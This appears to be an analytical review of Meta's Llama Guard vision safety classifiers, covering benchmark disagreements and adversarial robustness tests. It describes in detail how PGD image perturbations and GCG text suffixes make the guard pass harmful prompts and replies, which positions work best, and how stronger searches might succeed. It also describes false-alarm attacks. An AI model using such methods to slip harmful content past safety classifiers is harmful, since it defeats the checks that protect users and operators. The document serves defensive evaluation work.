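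The taxonomy that Wang and colleagues built on SPA-VL's shows how much the definitions can differ. It has 15 categories and 55 subcategories, including academic dishonesty, spam, rumours and traffic offences. Meta's 13 categories have no obvious place for helping a student cheat in an exam. A guard that followed Meta's policy perfectly would label such a reply "safe", and a test set based on the broader taxonomy would count that as a miss.

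Meta's own definitions vary too. The Llama Guard 4 card limits the sexual content category to erotica, while the longer descriptions in Meta's documentation include depictions of nude adults. For hate, the longer description also includes content that perpetuates negative stereotypes. An operator who pastes in the longer text is asking the model to apply a broader policy than the card's.

An experiment by Xiang and colleagues suggests how much the instructions matter. They had one model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B-Instruct, label 150 of their training examples and compared its labels with those of experts. Its accuracy was 90% with the team's own instructions and 62% with the default Llama Guard instructions. Recall rose from 78% to 86% with the Llama Guard instructions, but precision fell from 88% to 46%. The team's instructions also included worked examples and required a written analysis, so the change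 of policy may explain only part of the drop. But Llama Guard 3 Vision also had high recall and many false alarms on the same kind of data, which suggests that its false alarms come partly from Meta's instructions and not only from its limited ability.

The rival guards often had an advantage because their developers had trained or adjusted them on data like the test data. Wang and colleagues used validation data from BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL to decide how to convert the verdicts of three existing guards into training labels, and those two datasets supply four of their seven image tasks. Ant Group trained and tested its guard on different portions of some of the same datasets. The advantage can be large. LLaVAShield, another guard, has an F1 of 99% on prompts from MMDS, which its developers built, and 64% on BeaverTails-V. LLaVAGuard beats every other guard on its developers' test set, with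 75.6%, but scores 36.7% on VLGuard. The 92% recall that Meta reported for Llama Guard 3 Vision in 2024 may well be another case of a guard doing best on its own developer's data.

Wang and colleagues also tested both models on their own benchmark, SafeAtlas-Bench, where Llama Guard 4 scores 74.3% on replies and Llama Guard 3 Vision scores 55.5%. Part of that lead comes from the labels, because Llama Guard 4 was one of the three guards whose verdicts determined them for both prompts and replies. The seven external tasks don't have this problem, since their labels come from other teams.

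A tester could measure the effect of mismatched policies more directly by replacing the standard list of categories with each dataset's own policy and seeing how much the scores improve. This is possible because Meta trained Llama Guard 3 Vision to work with whatever categories the operator supplies.

Meta's 2025 figures suggest that mismatched policies are not the main problem. Even on examples and categories that Meta chose itself, Llama Guard 3 Vision caught only 31% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless ones. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, those rates would give an F1 of 44%. The same calculation for Llama Guard 4 gives 55%. Llama Guard 3 Vision averaged 40% in the tests by Wang and colleagues (without the image-only tasks) and 41% in Ant Group's, while Llama Guard 4 averaged 54% and 50%. These scores are not much lower than Meta's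 own error rates would predict, though the comparison is rough because the outside datasets contain varying shares of harmful items. The averages from Xiang and colleagues, 73% and 80%, are well above the prediction.

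## Tests against adversarial images and text

The error rates so far come from unaltered inputs. Chi and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 3 Vision on inputs altered to mislead it. With small changes to the image, the guard labelled 70% of harmful prompts as safe, up from 21%, and 22% of harmful replies, up from 6%.

Chi and colleagues write that Llama Guard 3 Vision is mainly meant to make chatbots safer in typical, benign use, and that no current method makes a machine learning model completely robust to manipulation. The guard still adds a layer of protection, because an attacker has to get past both it and the chatbot's own refusals.

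### The threat model

In Meta's tests, the attacker wants the guard to label harmful content "safe". The attacker has the guard's weights, which anyone can download, and can use them to compute how each change to the input affects the output. In the worst case Meta tested, the attacker also knows the chatbot's harmful reply while preparing the attack. Real attackers often would not know this reply, because a service with a working guard hides the replies it flags.

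These assumptions fit someone attacking a service that another organisation runs. People who run a chatbot on their own machines can leave the guard out. They may not need to trick the chatbot either. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that anyone with a chatbot's weights can remove its safety training by fine-tuning.

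Meta used two established attacks:

- Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes an image's pixels step by step to make the answer "safe" more probable, while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. It measures how often a changed picture can get harmful content past the guard within that limit, called the perturbation budget.
- Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) adds a string of text, usually gibberish, and revises it to make "safe" more probable. It measures how often an added string can get harmful content past the guard when the rest of the conversation stays the same.

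### Results

The image test used 100 harmful conversations, each with an image in the prompt. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can change each pixel by up to about 3% of the brightness range, which is hard to see. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the picture entirely.

| Perturbation budget | Harmful prompts labelled safe | Harmful replies labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21% | 6% |
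| 8/255 | 70% | 22% |
| 128/255 | 82% | 27% |
| 255/255 | 82% | 27% |

The text test used another 100 harmful conversations, without images.

| Where the attacker adds the string | Harmful prompts labelled safe | Harmful replies labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4% | 16% |
| User's prompt | 72% | 30% |
| Chatbot's reply | Not applicable | 75% |

Without an attack, Llama Guard 3 Vision missed more harmful prompts than harmful replies in the image test, while the opposite was true in the text test. This fits Meta's point that prompts with images can be ambiguous, since a written harmful request leaves less doubt about what the user means.

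The 21% in the image test is also well below the 38% of harmful prompts that the guard missed in Meta's main benchmark. With 100 prompts, chance would rarely produce so large a gap. The robustness test may have used more obviously harmful prompts, perhaps because each came from a conversation with a harmful reply.

The guard's miss rates differed before the attacks, so the following figures count only the items that it had caught. Both attacks stopped as soon as the guard answered "safe", so items that it had already missed stayed missed. At 8/255, the image attack reversed the verdict on 49 of 79 prompts (62%) and 16 of 94 replies (17%). The text attack reversed the verdict on 68 of 96 prompts (71%), on 14 of 84 replies (17%) when the string was in the user's prompt, and on 59 of 84 replies (70%) when it was in the reply.

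Both attacks worked most of the time when they altered the message the model was classifying, and about one time in six when they altered only the context.

### Why replies are harder to disguise

In response classification, an attacker who controls only the user's message cannot change the harmful words in the reply. Chi and colleagues conclude that the guard's classification depends mainly on those words and is largely unaffected by manipulation of the prompt. The results at 255/255 support this, since the guard still flagged 73 of the 100 replies when the attacker could replace the whole picture.

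A guard that classifies a reply mostly by its words will resist a manipulated image, but it may also miss replies that are harmful only because of what the image shows, such as "yes, mix those two". Later tests on other datasets pointed to the same weakness. Meta does not report how many of the 100 replies were harmful in this way. If most were harmful from their words alone, the 27% may be too low for conversations where the harm depends on the image.

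Adding the string to the reply was the most effective attack on response classification, but it would be hard to carry out. The attacker would have to prepare the string without knowing what the chatbot would say, then get it to produce a harmful answer ending in that exact string. A single string that worked with any answer would remove the need to predict the answer, but Meta did not test whether one exists. The attack is easier if the service uses an open-weight chatbot, because the attacker can run a copy and see its likely replies.

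### Whether the results are an upper bound

Chi and colleagues call their results a reasonable upper bound on the guard's vulnerability in practical scenarios, which fits what they allowed the attacker to know. They also kept the chatbot's reply fixed while they changed the image, although in a real service the chatbot would receive the changed image too. An image altered beyond recognition might fool the guard, but the chatbot could no longer answer a harmful question about the image's original content.

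For the same reason, the 82% for prompts at the two largest budgets is hard to interpret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that a budget of half the brightness range can turn any picture solid grey, and 128/255 is just over half. If a prompt is harmful only because of its image, and the attack erases the harmful object, "safe" may be the correct label. The 70% at 8/255 doesn't have this problem, since a person would still see the same picture.

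An upper bound requires an attack close to the best possible one, but Meta's searches were short, both stopping after at most 100 steps. Carlini and colleagues argue that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, and they advise testers to check that doubling the number of steps doesn't raise the success rate. Chi and colleagues report no such check for images. For text, they note that most successful attacks needed fewer than 50 steps, but this doesn't show how many of the failed attacks would have succeeded with more steps. Jain and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps in their tests against chatbots.

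The step size in the image test may also be too large. Chi and colleagues give it as 0.1 but do not state the scale of the pixel values. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a step of 0.1 is 25.5/255, more than three times the 8/255 budget. Each step would overshoot the limit, and bringing the change back within the budget would put almost every pixel at one end of its allowed range. The search would then skip all smaller changes, and a search with smaller steps might well have fooled the guard on more than 70% of prompts.

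If pixels instead run from 0 to 255, 100 steps of 0.1 can move a pixel by at most 10 levels. The attack would never have reached the limits of 128 and 255, so both rows of the table would describe the same attack, which would explain their identical results. But the results could also match because raising the limit above 128/255 doesn't help the attacker.

The levelling-off is a warning sign because, according to Carlini and colleagues, an attack with no limit should eventually succeed every time, and one that doesn't has probably been set up incorrectly. But they were writing about classifiers whose only input is an image. Llama Guard 3 Vision also reads text, and harmful text stays in place when the image is changed, so some conversations may be impossible to disguise by changing the image alone. The 27% ceiling for replies could therefore be real, as could the 82% for prompts if the other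 18 prompts were harmful in their wording.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used PGD, with a step size below the budget, to make Llama 3.2 Vision answer questions about images incorrectly. Meta built the guard on this model family. Llama's accuracy fell by 9.8 percentage points at a budget of 8/255 and by 10.2 at 255/255, while the accuracy of LLaVA, another open vision-language model, fell by 8.4 and 36 points. The levelling-off in Meta's test may therefore partly reflect how Llama 3.2 processes images.

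However, this support is weak. Before any attack, Llama 3.2 Vision answered 42.8% of the questions correctly, while Meta had reported 75.2%, and Fox and colleagues suspect that their own set-up caused the gap. The attack also did less damage at 128/255 than at 8/255, which should not happen in a sound test, though sampling error may account for part of the difference.

The 27% is also not enough to conclude that replies are safe from other image attacks. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that a model that withstands PGD should withstand any attack that relies on the same kind of gradient information. But they based this on searches from 100,000 random starting points per example, each run until it stopped improving. Meta doesn't describe a comparable search, and it did not test an attacker who changes the image and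 the text together.

Each test had only 100 conversations. A measured rate of 70% is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way, so the difference between 70% for images and 72% for text could be due to chance. The increases from 21% to 70% and from 6% to 22% are too large to be due to chance.

The 70% figure for prompts is therefore better read as a minimum for an attacker who has the weights and can submit an altered image. For replies, the assumptions about the attacker's knowledge raise the estimate and the short search lowers it, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

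### Meta's recommendations

Chi and colleagues recommend classifying both prompts and responses, so an attacker would need one input that gets both the prompt and the reply past the guard. In the image test at 8/255, the guard missed the reply in 22 of the 100 conversations, so at most 22 attacks could have passed both checks. If success on the prompt and success on the reply were unrelated, about 15 would have passed both. Meta did not run this combined test, and a stronger search would raise both the maximum and the estimate.

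Checking both the prompt and the reply also produces more false alarms. At the rates from Meta's 2024 benchmark, the two checks together would flag at most 6.8% of harmless exchanges (5.2% for prompts plus 1.6% for replies). With the 9% false positive rate for replies from Meta's 2025 test, the maximum would be about 14%.

Meta also advises operators to limit images in safety-critical applications, or to add a text-only guard. Changes to pixels cannot affect a text-only guard, but it will miss harm that depends on the picture. Fox and colleagues find the advice to limit images odd for a model that Meta designed as a ready-made safeguard for Llama 3.2 Vision.

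Another recommendation is adversarial training, which means training the model on manipulated inputs with the correct labels. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tried this on LLaVA in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. With an ordinary image encoder, adversarial training made the model worse on both normal and manipulated images. It helped only when they started with an encoder that had already been through large-scale adversarial training. If the same holds for Llama Guard 3 Vision, an operator would find adversarial training difficult to do alone, because fine-tuning the released model on manipulated images could make it worse, and a robust version would need a new encoder.

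Malik and colleagues also found a defence that needs less computation, which applies strong random transformations to each image before the model processes it. This restored much of the performance that ordinary models lost under attack. They tested it only against attackers who did not know about the transformations, and they did not test it on guard models.

Against GCG, Chi and colleagues suggest a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model rates as very improbable. Jain and colleagues found that such filters caught virtually all GCG strings in tests with five chatbots. But the filters also flagged 6% of ordinary prompts, or 9% when they scored the text in short stretches. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest passing suspicious prompts to further checks instead of rejecting them outright. Adding the short-stretch filter to both of the guard's checks could bring the share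 of harmless exchanges flagged to about 16%.

Chi and colleagues warn that more sophisticated attacks can probably get past these filters. When Jain and colleagues changed GCG to produce more natural text, the attack usually became much weaker, but one variant still passed the filter about a third of the time. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that a different text attack, BEAST, raised the average perplexity in only 9 of 21 examples. It concludes that filtering is useful alongside other defences but impractical on its own. A text filter also doesn't protect against changes to an image.

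### Attacks that cause false alarms

Meta tested only attacks that try to make the guard label harmful content safe. Chi and colleagues write in a footnote that the reverse, making a safe conversation look unsafe, does not seem to be a useful goal for an attacker. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, have since caused such false alarms on Llama Guard 3 Vision in about 78% to 84% of tests, and they argue that attackers could use them to deny service to ordinary users. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, had already reported the same weakness in the text-only Llama Guard 3. Running both classification modes does not protect against this kind of attack, because one false flag is enough to block an exchange.
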